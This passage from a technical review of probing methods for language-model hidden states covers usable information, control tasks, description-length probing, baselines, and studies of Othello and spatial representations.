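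This answers Pimentel and colleagues' objection by changing what a probe measures. They anticipated this change, urging researchers to study how easily information can be extracted and mentioning Xu and colleagues' work as a possible first attempt. They still disagree with much of the field about which probe to use, arguing that estimating mutual information requires the most accurate probe available, however complex. Usable information is defined relative to a family of probes, so it has no single best probe. A linear family suits the question of what the next layer could extract directly. Even then, *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) warns that the amount a model could extract is only an upper limit on what it does extract.

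A probe's score depends on the probe as well as the hidden state. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained two probes on the same layers of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. They compared wrong solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable with wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued. One probe gave the unrecoverable solution the higher score in 76% of random pairs, and the other did so in 40%. The probes differed in their training labels and several design details, so the hidden states alone did not determine which solution scored higher.

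### A fact that disappears and comes back

A small example shows how far mutual information and linearly usable information can diverge. Let a fact y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let b be an unrelated number that is also +1 or −1. At stage 1 the hidden state is (y, b). A linear probe can read y from the first number, so both measures are 1 bit.

The model now multiplies the first number by the second, which gives the state (yb, b) at stage 2. Multiplying these two numbers recovers y, so the mutual information is still 1 bit. But y now depends only on whether the two numbers match, as in the earlier toy case. This code is called XOR, or "exclusive or".

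The linearly usable information is zero. Here a linear probe with a softmax reduces to two weights and an offset. If all three parameters are zero, it answers 50% every time and its log loss is 1 bit. At that point the slope of the average loss is zero in every direction, because the four equally common states pull each parameter equally hard in opposite directions. The loss is also convex, or bowl-shaped, so a flat point must be its minimum. No linear probe of this kind can do better than a coin toss by log loss. (A hand-set threshold can classify three of the four states correctly, which is one reason to report log loss as well as accuracy.)

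If the model multiplies by b again at stage 3, the state returns to (y, b) and a linear probe succeeds once more. The stages form a pure chain, since each depends only on the one before. The linear score vanishes and then returns, even though the mutual information never changes.

### What accuracy guarantees

A successful probe does guarantee some mutual information. A result called Fano's inequality gives the minimum. For K equally likely values and a probe that errs with probability e,

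I(Y; S) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the probe's guess is right. The last term covers the uncertainty about which of the other K − 1 values is correct when the guess is wrong. With 39 equally likely cells and an accuracy of 35%, e is 0.65 and the minimum is

5.285 − 0.934 − 3.411 = 0.940 bits

With an accuracy of 13% it is

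5.285 − 0.557 − 4.566 = 0.162 bits

These are close to the accuracies in the maze experiment before and after reasoning, although the agent there may not have visited all cells equally often. Both bit figures are lower bounds, so the hidden state could have held all 5.29 bits at both stages, and the 0.78-bit difference does not show that the reasoning destroyed information.

The floors are also low because Fano's inequality assumes the worst case, in which a wrong guess gives no hint of the true cell. In the maze, 95.5% of guesses before reasoning and 60.8% after were within one step of the true cell. If we count errors in adjacent cells (at most four) separately from more distant errors, the same reasoning gives higher floors for the same hidden states and guesses, about 2.7 bits before reasoning and 0.9 bits after.

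Log loss gives another lower bound. Pimentel and colleagues show that mutual information is at least H(Y) minus the probe's average log loss. The gap is exactly the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A better probe therefore gives a tighter lower bound, but no probe score gives an upper bound.

### Explaining a fall

If a fall in accuracy remains after the checks on labels, alignment and data splitting, it has at least five possible explanations, and several may be true at once.

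The model may have re-encoded the fact in another linear format. A probe trained at an earlier stage then fails at the later stage, while a new linear probe trained there succeeds, as in case A. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a role-play in which two language models argued about whether they were conscious, and the direction for factual answers swung back and forth. A fixed probe's accuracy would have fallen and recovered repeatedly. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared post-training checkpoints rather than reasoning stages, and found that a fixed probe's accuracy changed differently from the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint. If refitting recovers only part of the lost accuracy, the format has probably changed, but something else must explain the rest of the fall.

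If the new format is nonlinear, as in the XOR code, newly trained linear probes fail as well. A more flexible probe on the same hidden states can test for this, with controls for what such a probe can learn by itself. Sometimes even a flexible probe is not enough, and the probe has to match a particular format. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained three kinds of probe to read the digits of a sum just before the model wrote it: a linear one, a small nonlinear network, and one that looked for digits arranged around a circle. Where the circular probe did worse than the model, the study concluded that the digits were in some other format. A model that answers correctly must have the information somewhere, so its accuracy is a useful check on a failed probe.

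That somewhere may be another token or layer. Subhnil and colleagues read one token per step at two fixed layers, which can miss anything stored elsewhere in the trace. To test for this, researchers can probe more sites, or measure how much a second site adds to the first. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the formula:

I_V(S → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, S)

If B is the original readout site and S is another site, a positive result means S holds usable information that B lacks. For any fact shown in the prompt, the prompt's own tokens are an obvious choice for S. How readable a fact is at a given site may also depend on whether the current step requires it, which Boolean logic puzzles are well suited to test.

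Reasoning can lower a probe's accuracy by adding variation to the hidden state, even when the fact is still there in the same format. The hidden state at the end of reasoning reflects what the model has just written, which differs from trace to trace. Variation along the direction that encodes the fact makes the fact harder to read, and more training data will not help. Variation in other directions would not affect a perfectly fitted probe, but a probe trained on few examples will fit some of it as if it were signal. In the maze experiment, the probe took 8,640 numbers as input per decision but had only about 2,430 training decisions, from about 114 distinct maze states. Repeated decisions from the same state gave the probe identical inputs before reasoning but different inputs after it.

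In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech as word vectors that ignore context. But Pimentel and colleagues' estimates were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish, which they attributed to the difficulty of fitting probes to finite training data. Xu and colleagues prove that the possible error in an estimate of usable information typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the richness of the family of probes. Researchers can check for this error by plotting a learning curve, training the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the scenes. If the late-stage score is still climbing when the early-stage score has levelled off, at least part of the gap between them comes from having too little data to fit the late-stage probe.

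The remaining explanation is erasure, meaning that the fact is no longer present at the readout site. Failed probes can make erasure more plausible but cannot prove it, because an untried probe might still succeed. The evidence is strongest when newly trained linear and nonlinear probes both score no better than their controls and more data does not help. In a pure chain, a successful probe at any later stage rules out erasure.

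Comparing hidden states directly avoids having to choose a probe. Researchers can take two prompts that differ only in the agent's position, append the same reasoning text to both, and measure the distance between the two states at the readout site. If the states agree to within rounding error for many such pairs, the site holds no information about the position beyond what is in the text. If they differ, some information survives, though it may be too weak or encoded in too complex a way for the model to use.

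## Tests of the probe itself: capacity, control tasks and baselines

A probe can score well because the model has worked out the answer or because the probe has worked it out itself. Suppose a hidden state contained only an exact copy of the prompt. A large neural network trained on such states could learn to find the agent's symbol in the grid and count the rows and columns to it. It would score perfectly, although the model had done nothing with the grid. Hewitt and Liang point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if a representation loses nothing about its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Transformers nearly meet this condition, since Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost always produce different hidden states. Researchers therefore need to ask how much a probe could achieve by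 itself, which depends on its capacity, meaning how complex a mapping it can learn.

### What a linear probe can memorise

Even a linear probe has a large capacity when its input is long. Take N examples with d features each, and label each one +1 or −1 in any way at all. A linear probe fits these labels perfectly if there are weights w and an offset b such that

w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every example i

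This is a system of N equations with d + 1 unknowns. It has an exact solution for every choice of labels if N is at most d + 1 and the examples are in general position, meaning that none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. For more than two labels, the same argument applies to each label separately, with a target of 1 for the examples that have it and 0 for the rest.

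In the maze experiment, the linear probe takes three concatenated hidden states as input, which gives it 8,640 features for about 3,200 decisions. It could fit random positions perfectly, just as it could fit the agent's true positions, so its training accuracy is not evidence that the hidden states encode position. Before reasoning, the probe must give all copies of a maze state the same label, but it can still fit any assignment of labels to the 142 states.

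With more examples than d + 1, some labellings become impossible. For points in general position, the number of two-way labellings that a linear probe can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

In the XOR example, N = 4 and d = 2, so 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings are linearly separable. The two exceptions are XOR and XOR with its labels swapped. When N = 2(d + 1), half of all labellings are separable, and for large d the share falls steeply as N increases beyond that point. With 8,640 features, that point is 17,282 examples.

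One remedy is to give the probe fewer features. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses probes to predict how the model Gemma-2-9B-IT will respond to an altered step in its reasoning. It first compresses 10,752 features to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. With 128 features, a linear probe has a 50% chance of fitting arbitrary labels on 258 examples, and practically no chance on thousands. The drawback is that the compression may discard a fact that lies along a direction with little variance.

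Testing on held-out examples rules out pure memorisation. If the labels are random and no example resembles another, a probe that fits its training data perfectly will still score at chance on new data. But held-out accuracy can mislead in other ways. The same word, room or maze state may occur in both the training and test data, so the probe can simply recognise it and recall its label. The probe may also have learned a rule that works on new examples but the model never computed. Or the label may correlate with something irrelevant, such as the length of the text.

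### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure the first of these, recognition and recall. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. To build the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, in proportion to how common the tags are, and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "dog" is given the adverb tag, it is labelled an adverb throughout the training and test data.

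The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The highest possible accuracy on this control task is roughly the share of test words that also occur in the training data. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high selectivity tags well but could not have done so by memorising words.

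Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers above its word vectors. They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences. On the first recurrent layer, the results in per cent were:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
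| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network tagged parts of speech 0.1 points better than the linear probe, but it was 21.6 points better at memorising random tags. Its small advantage in tagging parts of speech could easily come from its capacity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help here. With 40% dropout, the large network's selectivity was 4.1.

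Low selectivity does not prove that a probe's extra accuracy is spurious. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to identify which word each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, a selectivity of −0.7. The simplest probe, which combines pairs of hidden states using a single weight matrix, was more selective but scored only 89.0% on the real task. The network's 3.3-point advantage may come partly from information about sentence structure that the simpler probe cannot extract.

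Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first recurrent layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use that to guess its tag.

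### Does the control measure only the probe?

The argument for control tasks assumes that a representation cannot help a probe predict random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2 (a small transformer) and on a copy of it with random weights. A linear probe's control accuracy was 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the random one, while a nonlinear probe's was 69.6% and 45.7%. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe's capacity, because memorising a tag for each word requires recognising the word, and that was easier from the trained model's hidden states.

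Li and colleagues also tested their own method, which trains a short sequence of vectors to prompt the model for the label instead of attaching a probe. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. By this measure, it learned the most by itself. By accuracy on the random model, however, it learned the least, since it tagged parts of speech barely better than always choosing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 38.8%.

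The control task is still useful for comparing probes on the same hidden states, since any difference in control accuracy must come from the probes. It also shows how accurate a probe could be through recognising words and recalling their labels, whatever makes the words easy to recognise. Comparing selectivity between layers, models or stages of reasoning is riskier, because the hidden states affect both the task accuracy and the control accuracy. A rise in selectivity could mean that the fact has become easier to read or that individual words have become harder to recognise. Researchers should therefore report both accuracies as well as the difference.

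### Description length

Another way to account for capacity is to include the probe's complexity in its score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has a set of hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. They ask how many bits Alice must send for Bob to know all the labels. A good probe shortens the message because Alice only needs to send what it fails to predict. But she must also send the probe, and a complicated probe takes many bits to describe.

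They calculate the total in two ways. The variational code prices the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) + average log loss over weights drawn from β, summed over all labels

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The KL divergence between them is the number of bits needed to send the weights. It is small if the probe can predict the labels with only a few weights or with imprecise ones.

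The online code avoids sending the weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, retrain on both blocks, and so on:

L = t₁ log₂ K + the log loss on each later block of a probe trained on all earlier blocks

Suppose there are 1,600 labels with four possible values, and the first block contains 100 of them. Encoding that block takes 200 bits, or 2 bits each. If the probe then averages 0.8 bits per label on the next 300 and 0.4 on the last 1,200, the total is 200 + 240 + 480 = 920 bits. For a fact that takes more examples to learn, the averages might be 1.6 and 0.5 bits, for a total of 200 + 480 + 600 = 1,280 bits. The two probes might reach similar final accuracy, but the length of the online code also reflects how quickly they learned.

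On ELMo's word vectors, before any recurrent layer, a large nonlinear probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%). Judged by accuracy alone, the vectors would seem to encode random tags better than grammar. Description length, measured with an online code, gave the expected order, with 173,000 bits for parts of speech and 302,000 for the control task. Across ten probe settings, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, and description length never did.

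For part-of-speech tagging, Voita and Titov found a shorter online code on ELMo's first recurrent layer (96,000 bits) than on its second (115,000 bits). Parts of speech are therefore easier to read from the first layer by both description length and accuracy, even though selectivity is lower there. These findings are compatible because the control task also had a shorter code on the first layer (515,000 bits against 717,000), as one would expect if words are easier to recognise there. Selectivity helps to judge one explanation of a probe's success, but it does not rank layers by how well they represent a fact.

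Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). It suits comparisons between stages of reasoning because it shows whether a late-stage probe merely needs more data. For this comparison, probes at different stages must train on the same number of examples in the same order. A short code does not rule out a simple shortcut, however, because probes often learn shortcuts quickly.

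### Baselines without the trained model

#### Untrained networks

Rubin and colleagues' experiment showed that a probe can decode facts even from a network with random weights. An untrained baseline shows how much of a probe's score comes from the architecture and the input, and how much from what the model learned. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network and decoded parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as from ELMo's second layer. But selectivity was only 20.6, compared with 31.4 for the trained layer, so the two probes probably relied on different information. Description length separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a different tagging experiment, Voita and Titov found accuracies of 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, but the online code was 50% longer for the untrained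 network.

An untrained network cannot write sensible reasoning, so for a stage-by-stage experiment, researchers would have to feed it the trained model's text and probe it at the same tokens.

#### Text and simpler representations

An input-only baseline predicts the label without using the model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probes a model's hidden states as it reads short stories, trains one such baseline on sequences of three to five characters from the text. If this baseline matched the probe, the wording of the stories alone could explain the probe's score. The study also leaves whole types of scenario out of the training data, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising familiar events. For models that take images, the corresponding baseline replaces the picture with a blank one.

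After the first stage of reasoning, the text baseline has to include everything the model has written so far. If a trace contains the sentence "I am at row 3, column 5", a probe that reads the position a few tokens later may be picking up little more than those words. The baseline's capacity also affects the comparison. A baseline that uses short character sequences is poor at locating a symbol in a grid, even though a ten-line program can do it perfectly, so beating a weak text baseline shows little.

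Sometimes the best baseline is a simpler representation. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, tried to predict the latitude and longitude of 3,527 cities from the vectors for their names. They measured errors in kilometres, so instead of subtracting accuracies they calculated

PER = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

Probe error reduction (PER) measures how far the probe's error falls below its error on a control task, which shuffled the coordinates among the cities and was averaged over ten shuffles. With a small nonlinear probe, BERT-large scored 0.585, well above the zero that a useless representation would get. But Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context, scored 0.666, so the coordinates were no easier to predict from the contextual model. The probes were typically off by 2,500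 to 5,000 kilometres.

#### Position, length and counting

A probe may also rely on a correlation between the label and position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, inserted hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. They trained linear probes to predict which states would produce the right answer. On held-out questions, the probes' AUC for LLaMA 3.1 8B averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks (chance is 0.5).

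If states late in the reasoning are more likely to produce the right answer, a probe could score above chance just by reading position. A position baseline would measure how well the label can be predicted from only the token's index, the length of the trace and the fraction already written. A flexible baseline is better, because the relation between position and label may not be linear. A stricter test compares only states from the same point in different traces, where position cannot help.

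Counting is another shortcut. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small models to report the current nesting depth in a sequence of brackets, and a linear probe read the depth perfectly from the first layer of a transformer. Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so this result doesn't show that the model keeps track of which brackets are open. For example, "([" and "[(" have the same depth but need to be closed in different orders. Jiang therefore ran a further experiment that probed which brackets were open, at points where the count carried no information about the answer.

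### Probes of several sizes

Testing probes of different sizes shows whether a score depends on capacity. If a probe were solving the task itself, larger probes should do consistently better. Arghal and colleagues therefore compared decoders with one, two and four layers when they looked for an agent's plans. This argument is only suggestive, because larger probes also overfit more easily, which could hide the benefit of their extra capacity.

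A small probe may also fail because of how researchers arrange its input. Arghal and colleagues tried to decode a map of the grid by giving each probe a hidden state plus the coordinates of one cell and training it to predict what was in that cell. Linear probes did much worse than nonlinear networks, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. But a linear probe can only add a contribution from the hidden state to one from the coordinates. A change in the hidden state then shifts the odds of "agent" against "open space" by the same factor at every cell, so the probe cannot pick out one cell in one grid and a different cell in another. It would fail even if the agent's position were easy to read linearly from the hidden state. A fairer linear test would use a separate set of weights for each cell.

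### How much checking is enough

In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method's first years, Belinkov (2021) concludes that probes do not support absolute claims about how good a representation is but, with proper controls, do support relative ones, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another. He recommends setting lower and upper bounds for a probe's score, but does not expect every study to run every check. He notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences. The same difficulty arises with reasoning traces.

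Even a well-controlled probe gives little evidence about whether a model uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this by training models on data in which a linguistic property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states.

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues similarly ask researchers to report control tasks, use the simplest probe that will do, and repeat the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. They also cite a 2025 result that a complex enough mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement a chosen algorithm. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports linear and nonlinear probes side by side and keeps every version of a question on the same side of the split. Allowing versions on both sides changed its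 results by at most two points, so the leak was small in that case.

### Controls at successive stages

Control accuracy depends on the hidden states, so a control result from one stage can't be applied to the others. As a model reasons, it may repeat a room's name until the room is easy to recognise, or write so much other text that the room becomes hard to pick out. Either change affects how well a probe could do by recognising the room and recalling its label. Researchers therefore need to run the control task at every stage, with the same random labels and the same split.

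Researchers also have to choose which repeated item to assign random labels to. In part-of-speech tagging, it is the word. In a reasoning experiment, it could be a room, a character or a maze layout, as long as it occurs in both the training and test data and the label is not simply its name. If the probe has to identify which of 39 cells the agent is in, giving each cell a random new number leaves the task the same, because the probe only has to learn different names for the same cells.

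#### Shuffling whole trajectories

A second kind of control tests whether a score could come from chance or from a leak between training and test data. Researchers shuffle the labels, retrain the probe, and repeat this many times to see what scores arise when the labels have no connection to the hidden states.

Researchers should move labels between whole trajectories, not between individual steps. Neighbouring steps tend to have similar hidden states and similar labels. Shuffling labels between individual steps removes the similarity between neighbouring labels, which makes the control too easy to beat. If each trajectory instead receives another trajectory's complete label sequence, the labels stay as smooth and as balanced as before. A probe that can recognise a trajectory will then score above chance whenever parts of that trajectory are in both the training and the test data, which reveals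 the leak. It will also score above chance if the labels follow a common pattern over time, for example because every agent starts far from the goal. When trajectories differ in length, researchers can swap labels only between those with the same number of steps.

The choice also affects how surprising a result looks. The earlier example had four possible goal directions and a test set of 400 traces from 80 scenes. If researchers shuffled the labels trace by trace, accuracy would vary around 25% with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If they kept the five traces of each scene together, and the probe usually gave all five the same answer, the standard deviation would be about 4.8 points. A score of 33% is therefore 3.7 standard deviations above chance when shuffling by trace, but only 1.7 when shuffling by scene. Shuffling by scene gives the right comparison, for the same reason that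 standard errors should be clustered by scene.

#### Flat accuracy, falling selectivity

The following numbers are invented. A building has 200 rooms, 50 in each of four wings. A model reads a description of the building and plans a route for an agent, and each room is the agent's location in ten prompts with different goals and obstacles. Researchers train a linear probe to predict the agent's wing at four stages of the reasoning, using eight prompts per room for training and two for testing. For the control task, they assign each room a random wing and keep it the same in all ten prompts. Chance is 25% for both tasks, and the accuracies in per cent are:

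| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True wing | 88 | 88 | 87 | 88 |
| Random wing (control) | 36 | 49 | 66 | 80 |
| Selectivity | 52 | 39 | 21 | 8 |

The first row alone does not show that the model retained the agent's wing throughout, because by stage 4 the probe can learn a made-up wing for each room almost as well as the true one. With 2,880 features and only 200 rooms, a linear probe has ample capacity for this once the rooms are easy to tell apart. It could therefore reach most of its 88% by identifying the room and outputting the wing paired with it in training, even if the hidden state no longer grouped the rooms by wing.

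Falling selectivity cannot show whether that happened, because the control score would also rise if the model had kept the wing and made the room easier to recognise. The researchers can check by training the probe on all the prompts for 160 rooms and testing it on the other 40, where it cannot rely on recall. If the accuracies at the four stages are 86%, 86%, 85% and 86%, the wing is still linearly readable for rooms the probe has never seen. If they are 86%, 77%, 55% and 31%, the probe increasingly relied on recall, and the flat accuracy in the table was misleading.

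The control also helps explain a drop in accuracy. Suppose accuracy for the true wing drops from 88% to 68% between two stages. If control accuracy also drops from 49% to 29%, selectivity is unchanged, and most likely the hidden state has become noisier, making everything about the prompt harder to read. If control accuracy stays at 49%, the probe can recognise the rooms as well as before, and the loss is more specific to the wing.

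## Probes across layers: where spatial information appears and fades in a single pass

Many studies of spatial information probe every layer of a model at one token, in tasks where the model answers without writing any reasoning. This avoids having to align reasoning traces of different lengths. The studies also include some clear examples of information that seemed to be missing but was present.

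### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the move lists of 20 million random games, with one token for the square of each move. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet only 0.01% of the network's top predictions were illegal moves. The researchers tested whether the network tracked the board by training probes to predict from its hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty.

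Linear probes did badly, with an error rate that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes brought the error down to 1.7% at the seventh layer but only to about 25% on the random network, so the probes' capacity alone could not explain the improvement. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. It predicts moves for both players in turn, so they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The accuracies in per cent were:

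| Probe | Labels | Earliest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

The same year, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reported that the new labels also worked on a separately trained network, and even on one with a single layer.

The explanation is the XOR code again. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then

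colour = m × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. If the network stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can read either one but not their product. It can still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of the squares in the data of Li and colleagues were empty, so a probe that recognised the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probe for black and white levelled off at 75%, so it had probably learned little about colour.

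The hidden states encoded the board linearly, but relative to the player about to move. A colour probe trained only on Black's turns would work well on those turns and get nearly every disc wrong on White's. Navigation tasks carry the same risk. Suppose a model stores the agent's heading and, separately, whether the goal is ahead, behind, left or right. The goal's compass direction depends on both together, so a linear probe for "north" could fail. If the model began with compass directions and switched to left and right while planning a route, the compass probe's score would fall even though the model had lost no information. Researchers can check for this by probing for both kinds of label at every stage.

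#### Editing the board

Both teams also tested whether the network uses the board that their probes read. Li and colleagues altered the hidden states until the nonlinear probe's output changed for one chosen square. If the network uses this board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. They counted two kinds of error, illegal moves among the network's top predictions and legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59, so the network was not simply recalling similar games.

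They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards because it doesn't change the hidden states of earlier moves, and attention keeps bringing in information from those states. Nanda and colleagues achieved the same effect more simply by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction from their linear probe to the residual stream. This left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

In the second half of the game, however, the network often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could first read all 64 squares, so it does not need the complete board for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Their edits still worked in late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use the board alongside these rules.

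### Coordinates of real places

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the Llama-2 language models encode the locations of real places. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and used linear regression to predict latitude and longitude from the hidden state at the last token of each name. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, it was 0.911 at 60% of the model's depth, and a nonlinear probe did little better, at 0.926. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the linear probe's R² was 0.359.

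A probe could reach a high R² even if the model stored no map. If the hidden state encoded only the country, the probe could learn from its labels where each country lies and place every city at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country at a time out of the training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random predictions would give 0.5. The average was 0.071 with the country in the training data and 0.164 without it. The probes tended to put unseen countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. The model may therefore have its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude.

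### Three spatial tasks in one pass

A model can recall Los Angeles's location from its training data, but in a navigation problem it has to work out positions from the prompt. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, tested the second ability with three kinds of puzzle. In relational puzzles, the model reads facts such as "B is left of A" and "C is behind B" and locates the last entity relative to the first. In orientation puzzles, it follows a series of turns and gives the final heading. In program puzzles, it starts at (0, 0, 0), applies operations such as moves, reflections and rotations, and gives the final position.

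The model chose among four options by producing a single letter, with no written reasoning. At each layer, the researchers trained linear probes on 2,000 puzzles of each kind and tested them on 200. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the English puzzles were:

| Puzzle | Model accuracy | Probe target | Best R² | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 49% | Relative position | 0.37 | 19 |
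| Orientation | 28% | Final heading | −0.01 | 9 |
| Program | 62% | Final coordinates | 0.40 | 20 |

For the program puzzles, the paper's results table gives the values shown here, but its text gives a conflicting R² of about 0.25 around layer 16. The heading was not linearly readable at any layer, and the model's accuracy on orientation was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

#### How weak the signal is

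An R² of 0.37 means the probe's root-mean-square error is √(1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.79 times that of always predicting the average position. Using the hidden state therefore reduced this error by only about a fifth.

Simply counting words could do as well. The relative position of two entities is the sum of the steps on the path that links them. A regression could estimate this sum from how often "left", "right" and the other directions occur in the prompt, without working out which entities each fact connects. Facts on the path contribute to both the counts and the true position, while the other facts only add noise. If the directions are random,

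R² from counting = average number of steps on the path / average number of facts

The relational puzzles contain 3 to 10 facts, averaging 6.5. The generating procedure attaches each new entity to a randomly chosen earlier one, except that the last may not attach directly to the first. If every permitted choice is equally likely, the path averages about 2.8 steps and counting gives an R² of about 0.42. The probe's R² of 0.37 is therefore not evidence that the model combined the relations correctly. That score might still underestimate what the hidden state contains, because the probe had 3,584 features and only 2,000 training puzzles.

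#### What the decline can mean

Probe scores peaked in intermediate layers and fell sharply towards the last ones. An and colleagues conclude that the model builds spatial representations but does not preserve them in the layers that produce the answer.

The answer format could also explain the decline. The model had to answer with a letter, and the researchers varied which letter stood for the correct option. Once the model has matched a position to an option, it needs only the letter, which by itself carries no information about the position. Even a model that solved every puzzle could therefore show this decline.

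Late declines are also common for non-spatial information. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even the identity of the input token becomes harder to decode near the final layers. *Where meaning lives* (2026) found that the last layer was rarely the best place to decode the psychological properties of words, and warns against concluding that the information is gone. The final layers prepare a prediction of the next token, which can make other information less accessible to a linear probe.

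Sometimes the evidence that information is lost is stronger. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and probed the end-of-text token that summarises the caption. At the last layer, a linear probe for the spatial relation scored 0.066 on the study's own measure, and a nonlinear probe scored 0.086. A linear probe given only the caption's words, without their order, scored 0.359. The nonlinear probe had reached 0.214 in an early layer, so its low score at the last layer is less likely to be due to a nonlinear code that it missed. CLIP compares only the end-of-text token with the image, so it can't recover the relation from the other tokens.

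For the program puzzles, An and colleagues also used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. The second run followed a program with one operation changed. Patching shifted the model's output towards the other program's result most strongly at layers 14 to 18, and had little effect at the final layers. This fits the idea that the model had already used the spatial information before it faded. (Replacing the entire final state of the last token would transfer the other run's output, so the late patches must have left at least part of that state in place.)

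The results for other models are harder to interpret. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the table lists the best relational and program probes at layer 31, but the model has only 28 layers. The probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an R² of 0.38 for relative position, slightly above Qwen's, but the model chose the right letter on only 4% of the English relational puzzles. Guessing would give 25%, so the low score probably comes from how the researchers elicited or scored its answers.

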